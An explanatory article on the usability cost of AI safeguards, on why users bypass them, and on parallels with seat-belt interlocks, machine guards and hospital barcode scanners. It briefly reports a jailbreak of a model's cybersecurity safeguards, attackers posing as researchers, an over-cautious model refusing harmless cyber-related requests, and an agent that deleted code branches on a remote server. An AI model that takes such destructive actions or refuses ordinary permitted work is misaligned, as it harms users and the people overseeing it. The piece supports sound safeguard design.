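# Designing AI safeguards that reduce usefulness so that users accept them

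## What do AI safeguards cost users, and how do users get around them?

Until Anthropic changed the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, its programming agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that these prompts stopped people from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers responded by turning them off. The agent then worked without interruption, and nobody checked what it did.

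A safeguard is any measure that limits or checks what an AI system does in order to prevent harm. Most safeguards also make the system less useful to people who use it for ordinary purposes, who may lose answers, quality, time, money, privacy or control. When they lose enough, they look for a workaround, which is a way to get the work done without the safeguard having its intended effect. How much a safeguard protects people therefore depends on both how well it works when it is on and how often users leave it on.

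### Classifiers, thresholds and two kinds of error

Developers train AI models to decline dangerous requests. They also run a classifier beside the model, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request, an answer or an action should go through, and they search past conversations for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company uses all three safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, because it considers none of them reliable alone.

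When a classifier flags a request, the provider (the company that runs the model) can refuse it or use a fallback, which means handing it to a less capable model. Agents, which act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, often have another safeguard, the permission prompt, which requires the user to approve an action before it runs.

Most of these measures work only while the provider runs the model on its own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. A person who runs such a model at home still gets whatever refusal training its developer gave it, but runs it without the developer's classifiers and logs.

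Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request or action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold, the score at which blocking begins. Suppose that 100 requests arrive, 5 of them harmful and 95 harmless, and that a classifier scores each from 0 (surely harmless) to 100 (surely harmful). With invented figures, three possible thresholds might give these results:

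| Block at a score of | Harmful requests stopped | False negatives | False positives | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 2 | 3 | 1 | 94 |
| 50 or more | 4 | 1 | 8 | 87 |
| 20 or more | 5 | 0 | 30 | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 stops three more harmful requests and blocks 29 more harmless ones. No threshold stops every harmful request and allows every harmless one, because the classifier scores some harmless requests as more dangerous than some harmful ones. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

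Even at the middle threshold, 8 of the 12 blocked requests are harmless, and that share rises as misuse becomes rarer. If only 5 requests in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would block 4 harmful requests and about 840 harmless ones.

A safeguard can block far fewer harmless actions without missing proportionally more dangerous ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports Anthropic's measurements of a classifier that vets the coding agent's actions in place of the user. A first, deliberately strict check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of the actions the first had flagged cut false positives about twentyfold, to 0.4%, but raised misses less than threefold, to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

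A stricter threshold can protect less if it leads more people to work around the safeguard. The bypass rate is the share of use in which people switch a safeguard off, avoid it or make it ineffective. Net protection is the share of harmful events that the safeguard still stops once bypassing is counted. Suppose the strictest threshold in the table leads people to move 40% of their use to a tool without the classifier, and the middle one 10%. If the same proportions apply to harmful requests, the strictest threshold stops 5 × 0.6 = 3 of them and the middle one stops 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

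That result depends on the proportions. They are plausible for an agent's accidental mistakes, which can happen in anybody's session, but much less plausible for deliberate misuse. A biologist who gives up on an over-cautious model wasn't sending it weapons requests, so net protection doesn't change and the biologist bears the loss.

### What users pay

Safeguards most obviously reduce usefulness by refusing requests. SC Media reported that when Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Anthropic had knowingly given the model a wide safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

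A fallback inconveniences users less than a refusal because they still get an answer, though from a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that their requests may go to GPT-5.2, an older model, if automated detection mistakes their work for misuse. On Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers also scan files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Anthropic labels each fallback answer with the model that produced it.

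Some safeguards delay users' work. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews activity that has crossed certain thresholds, and it accepts that this will sometimes affect legitimate security work. Permission prompts take only seconds each, but someone has to be there to answer them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Martin Emde, of the AI tools team at the business software company Gusto, saw "permission fatigue" slow the engineers down.

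Identity checks require both effort and personal information. An individual who wants looser cybersecurity limits from OpenAI has to check their subscription plan, extra account security, hardware security keys and identity verification. Other users face a check without having asked for special access. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a new estimate can move an adult's account into the teenage version until the owner proves their age. That may mean submitting an official ID or a selfie video to an outside company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many of the affected adults minded this more than the extra click.

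Companies notice data retention requirements immediately, though individual users may never do so. Retention helps detect misuse that shows up only across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI describes a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. To catch this kind of misuse, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage with Fable 5. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but the rule did affect organisations with agreements that nothing would be stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found the model difficult to use on those terms. OpenAI told reporters that its own new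 system could detect risks over time without access to sensitive customer data, so the burden on customers depends partly on how the safeguard is engineered.

Safeguards can also raise the price of using a model, because running a second system beside it takes computing power. Anthropic put this overhead at 23.7% for the first generation of one type of classifier and roughly 1% for the next. Anthropic also bills for some requests that its biology classifiers refuse before the model produces any output, in order to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards expensive. A student whose harmless question triggers such a classifier can also be charged.

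### What users do about it, and what the provider can see

People respond to these costs in a handful of ways, and the provider's view of them varies a great deal.

| What the user does | Example | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request | Edits a flagged message and sends it again | Both versions, but not the reason for the change |
| Switches the safeguard off | Starts a coding agent with no permission prompts | The setting, session by session |
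| Grants a blanket exemption | Tells the agent never to ask about a whole class of commands | The rule, where the product reports its settings |
| Approves without reading | Clicks "yes" out of habit | The click, but not the attention behind it |
| Changes tool | Moves to a rival's model or an open-weight one | At most, a drop in use |
| Gives up | Drops the task or never asks | An abandoned conversation, or nothing |

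Rewording is the hardest workaround to interpret. Anthropic's help page advises users to edit a flagged message and retry. A nurse who adds that a question concerns a patient's dose gives the classifier better information, and the safeguard has arguably worked as intended. Someone who hides the purpose of a request leaves the same record, a blocked message followed by a different one that goes through.

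Some exemptions weaken a safeguard much more than others. A rule that lets a coding agent run a text formatter exempts one harmless action, while one that lets it run any Python program exempts almost everything, because a Python program can do almost anything. Users can write either rule quickly and may not notice how much more the second one allows.

Providers can count how many sessions use these settings. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. But providers can only infer inattention, usually from an approval rate too high for users to be reading carefully.

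The table includes giving up, though it is not strictly a workaround, because the user abandons a harmless task and no harm is prevented. Like changing tools, giving up also distorts the provider's logs. If fewer requests are blocked this month than last, the classifier may have improved, or the users it annoyed may have left. The provider cannot tell which from its logs alone, so it also needs surveys of users or data from their employers.

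### Well-meaning users and attackers

Both well-meaning users and attackers get around safeguards, but only attackers want what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Their behaviour differs mainly in persistence. Ordinary users take the easiest way to finish their work, which may be a rival product, while a determined attacker will keep testing one system for weeks. Attackers also use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. An ordinary user who rewords a question usually wants an answer that the safeguards should have allowed the first time.

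Legitimate users and attackers run into the same safeguards because their requests can be identical. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which someone might do either to fix them or to break in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two similar examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers exploit this similarity by presenting dangerous work as routine research. Knowing whose account a request comes from is only a partial solution, since some misuse involves credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

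Safeguards against attackers also affect legitimate users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but said it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had also found in tests that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so both programmers and attackers blocked by the new classifier could get equivalent help elsewhere.

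Some harm happens without an attacker. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. Permission prompts exist largely to prevent such mistakes, and the person who switches them off is often the first to suffer. Without a biology classifier, the possible victims are strangers. A user who considers only their own interests therefore has some reason to keep permission prompts but almost none to put up with the classifier.

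### The alignment tax

The EA Forum, a discussion site, defines the alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it act as people intend) compared with building an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two responses that the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished: companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can find ways to reduce it.

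In experiments, safeguards that make a model less useful usually do so by reducing its ability. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) steered language models towards helpful and harmless behaviour by placing 14 sample conversations before each request. Small models became worse at other tasks, including writing code, while large ones performed about as well as before. Training can reduce ability more than prompting does. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and found that safety training restored their safe behaviour but made their reasoning worse.

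Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the quantity exactly. If J is a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, then

tax = max(0, J before safety training − J after it).

The tax is 6 points for a model whose score drops from 80 to 74, and zero for one whose score rises to 82. One training method compares, at each step, the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. In the reported tests, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, safety improved without loss of general reasoning ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also treats the tax as a set of trade-offs to measure, and warns against assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

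These are burdens on the developer, and they only partly overlap with the burdens on users. Worse reasoning affects both, because it gives users weaker answers. A permission prompt doesn't change the model's parameters and would not lower its score on any reasoning test, but it can make a programmer lose an afternoon. A burden can also shift between users and the developer. Claude Code subscribers paid for the computation used by the action classifier until August 2026, when Anthropic stopped charging for it on most subscription plans.

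Christiano's two responses also apply to users, but the first, accepting the alignment tax, is harder to secure from them. A few companies decide whether to accept the tax, and a law or an agreement among them can hold them to it. Hundreds of millions of users decide whether to accept a safeguard, and they decide again every time they see a prompt or a refusal.

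## Why do people who mean no harm bypass protections?

Many of the explanations for why people bypass safeguards come from computer security, though drivers, nurses and factory workers do it too. Security researchers took up the question in the 1990s and mostly studied passwords. Security departments tended to blame rule-breaking on careless staff, so the researchers asked staff why they broke the rules.

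### Rules that people cannot work with

In 1999, Angela Sasse, a computer scientist at University College London, and Anne Adams published an influential early study, *Users Are Not the Enemy*. Sasse says in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the rising cost of password resets at BT, the British telecommunications company, led to the study. She and Adams collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction company.

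Half of the respondents to Adams and Sasse's questionnaire wrote their passwords down in some form, often because of the rules themselves. People who had to remember many passwords and keep changing them chose easy ones or kept them on paper, so rules meant to increase security reduced it. Staff who worked in teams shared passwords because individual ones didn't suit the way they worked. Getting round one rule also made people respect the others less. Adams and Sasse concluded that most users cared about security as long as they saw a need for it.

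The study relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, so it could not show how often a written-down password led to a break-in. Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to tell users more about the threats. Herley (2009) disputed this remedy in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, arguing that the security experts were the ones who needed educating about risk, because users had judged it better.

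Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, studied what employees do instead of following official security rules. They analysed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it, but many still broke the rules. Forty-seven said that following the rules slowed their work, and 53 had found that a security measure blocked it. Thirteen mentioned staff using colleagues' accounts because their own took so long to set up. One new team member waited about four months for access and got it only when he was about to leave.

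Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the substitutes that security-conscious employees devise when they think they cannot follow the official policy. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Others wrote down passwords they rarely used and hid or protected the paper. These people wanted to be secure, but they could guard only against the risks they knew about. For example, someone who finds the memory stick may well be able to recover the deleted files.

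By contrast, nineteen of the employees interviewed said they complied with a measure because it took very little effort or came with something they had to do anyway, such as clearing a desk in an office where nobody had a fixed seat.

The interviewees volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The counts record how many people raised a problem, not how often it led to a violation. The study also didn't measure whether shadow security prevented any breaches, so its results don't show how much worse these substitutes were than the official rules.

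### The compliance budget

Employees who break one rule often follow several others. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) tried to explain this by asking 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits for themselves and those they perceived for the company. Beautement and colleagues found that people comply until the total effort they put into security reaches a limit, their "compliance budget", after which compliance declines.

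Sasse explains that the burden accumulates over tasks, and that the burden a user perceives matters more than what anyone could measure. The perceived burden includes mental effort, delay, failed attempts and having to start a task again. If an agent stops at a permission prompt just as a programmer leaves for an hour's lunch, the burden includes an hour's delay.

If people will put only limited effort into following safeguards, each safeguard leaves less for the others. Someone who already spends half an hour a day logging in, one of Sasse's examples, may refuse a short check that a colleague with fewer logins would accept. Adding a safeguard of little value can therefore make people neglect a valuable one. Herley compares people who write security rules to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, since each takes a little more of users' attention and nobody is responsible for the total.

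The theory's weak point is that nobody can observe the budget directly. Seventeen interviews can show that employees think about effort this way, but they can't establish how much effort is too much. Without a separate measure, a researcher can explain any refusal afterwards by saying the budget had run out. Sasse's group was trying to develop such a measure through laboratory studies, using a modified version of NASA's questionnaire on perceived workload.

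*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, partly supports the theory. Nearly two thirds rated at least half of the listed supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and some of these demands were associated with approving code the developer did not fully understand.

A fixed budget would also suggest that developers who put a lot of effort into reviewing an agent's code put less into checking its actions, such as running commands or opening files. Wu and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Conscientious developers may have larger budgets. A survey that questions each person once can't settle the matter, because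 the theory is about how one person's behaviour changes as the burden grows.

### Who pays for the loss

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, estimated how much effort it takes users to follow security advice and compared it with the harm the advice could prevent. One of his examples is phishing, in which criminals imitate the website of a bank or shop to steal passwords. Experts advised users to check web addresses for signs of phishing.

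At the time, about 180 million American adults were online. If each of them spent a minute a day reading web addresses, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour, that time would cost $15.9 billion a year. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents per user. Even if following the advice stopped all phishing, it would cost about 265 times as much as it saved.

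Following the advice to check addresses would also take users more time than it could save. About 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year. If each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year to phishing, while checking addresses would take 365 minutes.

Customers who ignored the advice were mainly risking the bank's money. American regulations limited their liability to 50 dollars for an unauthorised transfer reported within two days, and several large banks promised to repay everything.

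Herley describes the effort people spend avoiding online crime as an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Most of these people would never have become victims. His most extreme example is browser warnings about faulty security certificates. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm, and users had learned from experience that the warnings were false alarms.

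Herley acknowledges that the data were poor. Nobody knew, for example, how many accounts criminals had broken into because of weak or reused passwords. His estimate of phishing losses also counts only the thefts that happened despite the precautions people were already taking, so it can show that a new daily chore isn't worth adding, but not that everyone could safely abandon the old ones. He demonstrates that ignoring the advice would be a reasonable choice, but doesn't establish that users ignored it for that reason.

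The argument also depends on the size of the harm. Herley's test is that the burden of a precaution should be smaller than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. A precaution that takes a minute a day fails this test when the harm is ten hours of phone calls to a bank. It might pass easily if the harm were an epidemic, even a very improbable one, although the user would still have little personal reason to spend the minute.

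### The user's choice as a formula

These studies suggest a rule for a user who decides purely by weighing costs. The user complies if

C < (s × p × L) + (q × F)

Here C is the burden that complying places on the user, p is the probability of a loss that complying would prevent, L is the size of that loss, and s is the share of it that the user would bear. The chance that someone notices the bypassing is q, and the penalty is F.

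Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer for permission 100 times a day, and each prompt takes 5 seconds to read and answer. Over 230 working days, this adds up to 115,000 seconds, or about 32 hours, which costs about 1,600 dollars at 50 dollars an hour. A hundred prompts a day is not extreme, since *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who would otherwise face hundreds in a single session.

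Suppose also that reading the prompts removes a 1% yearly chance of a 500,000-dollar loss, for instance from the agent deleting a customer database. The prompts are then worth 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 dollars a year to everyone combined, about three times what they cost. But if the programmer would bear only 1% of the loss, the prompts are worth 50 dollars a year to the programmer and cost the programmer 1,600. Unless there is a penalty, the programmer is better off without them and has a reason to disable them.

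The following table gives the point at which complying would start to pay for this programmer, if only one thing changed.

| What changes | Original value | Value at which complying breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 100 a day | About 3 a day |
| Programmer's share of the loss | 1% | 32% |
| Penalty, if the employer notices 1 bypasser in 10 | None | 15,500 dollars |

Few employers could impose a penalty that large for skipping prompts. Kirlappos and colleagues also doubt that punishment works where rule-breaking is widespread, because a company would have to discipline too many people, and a penalty it doesn't enforce deters nobody.

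A salaried employee's employer pays for the 32 hours, but the employee still loses progress on the work that managers use to judge performance. A manager who rewards fast delivery therefore increases what staff lose by following any safeguard.

Sometimes people cannot follow a rule however hard they try. Kirlappos and colleagues treat such rules as a separate cause of non-compliance, alongside the high burden of complying and lack of awareness. A biologist is in this position if her legitimate questions trigger a classifier no matter how she words them.

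### Habit, trust and misunderstanding

Few people make such calculations, so the formula is worth checking against what they report. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

Many of the participants' answers are consistent with this explanation. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". In the survey, 77% of respondents said they were more careful with requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, which can do more damage than requests to read files.

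A third of respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Reading time and the possible loss don't easily explain why people became less careful, because neither decreases with repetition. Some of these users may have learned from experience that their agent rarely does anything harmful, which would be a sensible reason to relax. Others may have stopped noticing the content of the requests, an effect psychologists call habituation.

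People also bypass protections because they misunderstand them. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities deal with security notices, summarises earlier research in which users dismissed notices because they had grown used to them or misunderstood the warning or the system behind it. Such mistakes are easy to make with AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that users' approval decisions had contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

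A user in that position cannot estimate the probability or the size of the loss, so the formula has to use what the user believes they are. Those beliefs may be overconfident. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents thought they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood this only partly or not at all.

Ignorance of the danger explains less than one might expect. Wu and colleagues asked developers whether they knew of any security or privacy incident, or any worrying practice, involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The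 survey can't show what causes the difference, but it suggests that telling developers about past incidents would not be enough to make them read approval prompts.

Trust affects the decision too. Salerno and colleagues found that 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. Distrust of the people who make the rules can also lead to bypassing. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that burdensome security creates resentment, which discredits everything the security department says and discourages staff from following even the rules that take little effort. An employee who weighed the effort of each rule separately would still follow the easy ones. Eight of their interviewees felt that the company ignored the security problems they reported.

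People also copy one another. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, cites research showing that employees become more inclined to break the rules when they see colleagues or supervisors behave insecurely. They may conclude that the company won't punish them, which the formula would cover, or they may just be doing what others do.

Finally, some people are much more cautious than others whatever the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. If developers had assessed the risk afresh for each kind of work, the kind of work would probably have accounted for more. But 70% of the variation was unexplained, some of which may reflect individual judgements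 about particular tasks.

The formula is still a reasonable guide to which safeguards large numbers of people will bypass. It is less reliable for predicting what happens when a designer makes a safeguard less burdensome. Someone who switched off an agent's prompts a year ago won't see that they have become rarer, and so has little reason to switch them back on.

### How much protection remains

The earlier comparison of a strict and a moderate threshold rests on a simple formula. If the detection rate is the share of harmful events that a safeguard catches when it is working as intended, then

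net protection = (1 − bypass rate) × detection rate

If a strict check catches 95% of harmful events when used, but people bypass it in 60% of use, it stops 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of harmful events. A milder check that catches 80%, and that people bypass in 5% of use, stops 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, twice as many. The strict check does better only if people bypass it in less than 20% of use, since 0.80 × 0.95 also equals 76%.

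A developer who counts the users who have switched the check off, but not those who approve without reading, will overestimate the protection. Good figures for both groups are hard to get. None of the workplace studies from 1999 to 2014 described above measured the two together, although *Science of Human Circumvention of Security* (Xie, Blythe and colleagues, 2014) lists the net effect of circumvention among its project's research aims.

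The formula assumes that risk is even across all use, so that the 60% of use without the check contains 60% of the harmful events. If that is wrong, the developer should replace the bypass rate with the share of harmful events that occur in bypassed use. For the strict check, with the same 60% of use bypassed, this makes an enormous difference:

| Who bypasses the strict check | Share of harmful events in bypassed use | Net protection |
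|---|---|---|
| Mostly low-risk users | 20% | 76% |
| A cross-section of users | 60% | 38% |
| Mostly high-risk users | 90% | 9.5% |

A low bypass rate can be misleading for the same reason. If the 5% of use that escapes the milder check contained half of all harmful events, the check would stop 40% of those events instead of 76%. The share could be even higher with deliberate misuse, because the few people who intend harm have the strongest reason to bypass the check.

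The evidence on which ordinary developers bypass protections is mixed. Wu and colleagues' respondents included 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to check the agents' actions less. Both results suggest that net protection is lower than the simple formula implies.

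Individual users, however, seem to save their attention for the requests that worry them. Only 21% of Wu and colleagues' respondents often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, the lowest figure for any type of action. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. Such selective attention would make net protection higher than the formula implies. All of these figures are self-reported, though. To find out which effect is larger, a provider would have to compare the number of harmful incidents in sessions with and without the safeguard.

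## What happened when cars, factories and hospitals added safeguards that got in the way?

Cars, factory machines and hospital equipment had intrusive safeguards long before AI systems did, and researchers have often been able to observe how people responded to these safeguards instead of relying on what people said.

### The car that would not start

From January 1972, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), let manufacturers fit either protection that needed no action from the driver, such as air bags, or a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if the car was driven with someone in front unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers soon learned to silence it by leaving the belt buckled behind them, so NHTSA required an interlock on 1974 models, which let the engine start only if the people in the front seats first sat down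 and then pulled out or fastened their belts.

NHTSA had hardly tested the idea. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) mentions only one earlier agency-funded study, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with an interlock, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 23% in cars with neither. The difference between interlock and buzzer could have been due to chance. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

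On the road, the interlock did much better than the buzzer. In 1975 a researcher named Robertson published counts of belt use at 138 sites in six urban areas:

| Model year and system | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, buzzer and light | 25% |
| 1973, buzzer and light | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 59% |

NHTSA measured 67% belt use in interlock cars across 19 cities. Drivers could not set off with a working interlock unless they at least pulled out the belt, so the 41% whom Robertson found unbelted had presumably disabled it, tricked it or unbuckled after starting the engine. Even so, belt use was about twice as high as with the buzzer. The gain shrank as more owners disconnected the system. Still, a later NHTSA survey, described in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, attributed higher belt use in 1974 and 1975 models to the interlock.

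Public anger ended the seat belt interlock requirement before tampering could undermine it. According to Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate special prosecutor. Some of the irritation came from having to buckle up just to idle the engine, when there was little danger. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a continuous buzzer.

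NHTSA settled for a seat-belt reminder, a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. Hardly anyone could object to it, but it had no measurable effect. Among people driving rental cars out of Phoenix airport, 13.1% of those whose cars had the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those whose cars didn't.

Belt use rose later, mainly because of the law. States began to require belts after 1984, and by 1992 their laws covered 93% of Americans. In 2002, 80% of people wore belts in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, compared with 69% in other states. Use was also about 6 percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs totalled at least $30. States with strict laws may differ in other ways, but the Transportation Research Board attributes most of the gains of the 1990s to stronger laws and well-publicised enforcement.

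Carmakers also brought back reminders that were more insistent than the chime but milder than the interlock. Ford introduced one around 2000 that sounded on and off for several minutes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that 76% of drivers wore seat belts in cars with the reminder, compared with 71% in cars without it.

In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection to interlocks or seat belt laws by two to one. Most Americans later obeyed the laws, so early hostility to a safeguard doesn't reliably predict whether people will eventually live with it.

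### Machines that nobody could set up with the guard closed

Many factory machines have an interlocking guard, such as a door with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens it. German accident investigators kept finding guards that workers had deliberately disabled, but the accident statistics didn't record tampering. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate how common tampering was. The HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers, published their report, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*.

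*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents thought that workers had tampered with 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The 37% is an average of opinions, not a count, and safety specialists employed by the companies put it lower, at just under a third. DGUV still hosts a press release from its predecessor federation that wrongly applies the 37% to machines instead of devices.

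The full German report, also available from DGUV, describes 202 cases of tampering that inspectors found or that staff pointed out to them. The tampering was not limited to old machines, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. Disabling a guard took 12 minutes on average. Operators often said that this sped up their work or let them see what the machine was doing. On about 30 to 40% of the machines tampered with for set-up or automatic operation, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working, so operators could not have followed the rules without stopping work.

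When workers disabled a guard for one task, 69% of the time they didn't restore it for automatic operation. A guard that obstructs a ten-minute adjustment can therefore give no protection for the rest of the day.

Operators rated the danger of tampering with the machines' safeguards at 2.5 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents, though not always because of the tampering. Companies tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of cases, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's technicians had shown how to do it.

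KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) advises designers to start by removing the reason to tamper. Only then should they make tampering harder, for instance with switches that respond only to a coded part, and program the machine to detect it. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) recommends that manufacturers remove the reason by considering every task people will do on the machine, including cleaning and clearing faults, and providing a safe way to do each one. During set-up, for example, a trained worker might use a hand-held control to move parts while standing inside the guarded area. The guide recommends that future operators then help check whether any reason to tamper remains.

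The international standard on interlocks, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), counts defeating a switch with a coin or adhesive tape as reasonably foreseeable. A manufacturer who follows it can't blame such tampering on the worker alone.

Evidence that these design rules reduce tampering is indirect. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. About 45% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

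Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines overall and on 40% in wood and metal firms. Metalworking may still have improved since 2006, because the earlier estimate counted devices rather than machines, and a machine with several devices counts as defeated if workers disable only one. In companies where managers tolerated tampering, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and accidents caused by it were twice as common. Managers who ignore disabled guards may neglect other precautions too, which would explain part of the gap in accidents.

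### Barcodes on the doorframe

Hospitals introduced barcode scanners to stop nurses from giving a patient the wrong drug or dose. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns the nurse if they don't match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008) studied how staff used scanners at five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and examined the computer logs.

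Researchers identified 15 kinds of workaround for hospital barcode scanning and 31 causes. Some nurses scanned copies of patients' wristband codes attached to doorframes, carts or the nurses' own belts. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in a dose. The causes included dead batteries, chewed or soaked wristbands, carts too large for the patient's room and reluctance to wake sleeping patients. A few nurses skipped their own visual checks because they trusted the scanner to catch everything.

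At four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and for 4.2% of the patients. In more than three quarters of the medicine overrides, they reported only that the barcode would not scan. In about 5,000 others, the medicine had no readable barcode. These were largely equipment and supply problems, but an employer who saw only the override rate might have blamed careless nurses.

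The logs also miss some of the most dangerous workarounds. If a nurse scans the copy of a patient's barcode on the doorframe, the log records a correct check even if the wrong patient is in the bed. Koppel and colleagues couldn't say how often each workaround occurred or how many patients it harmed.

The scanners still prevented mistakes. In one year, 23,828 warnings at the four hospitals apparently led staff to switch to a different medicine or patient. That is nearly 4 such warnings for every 1,000 times staff gave a medicine or identified a patient.

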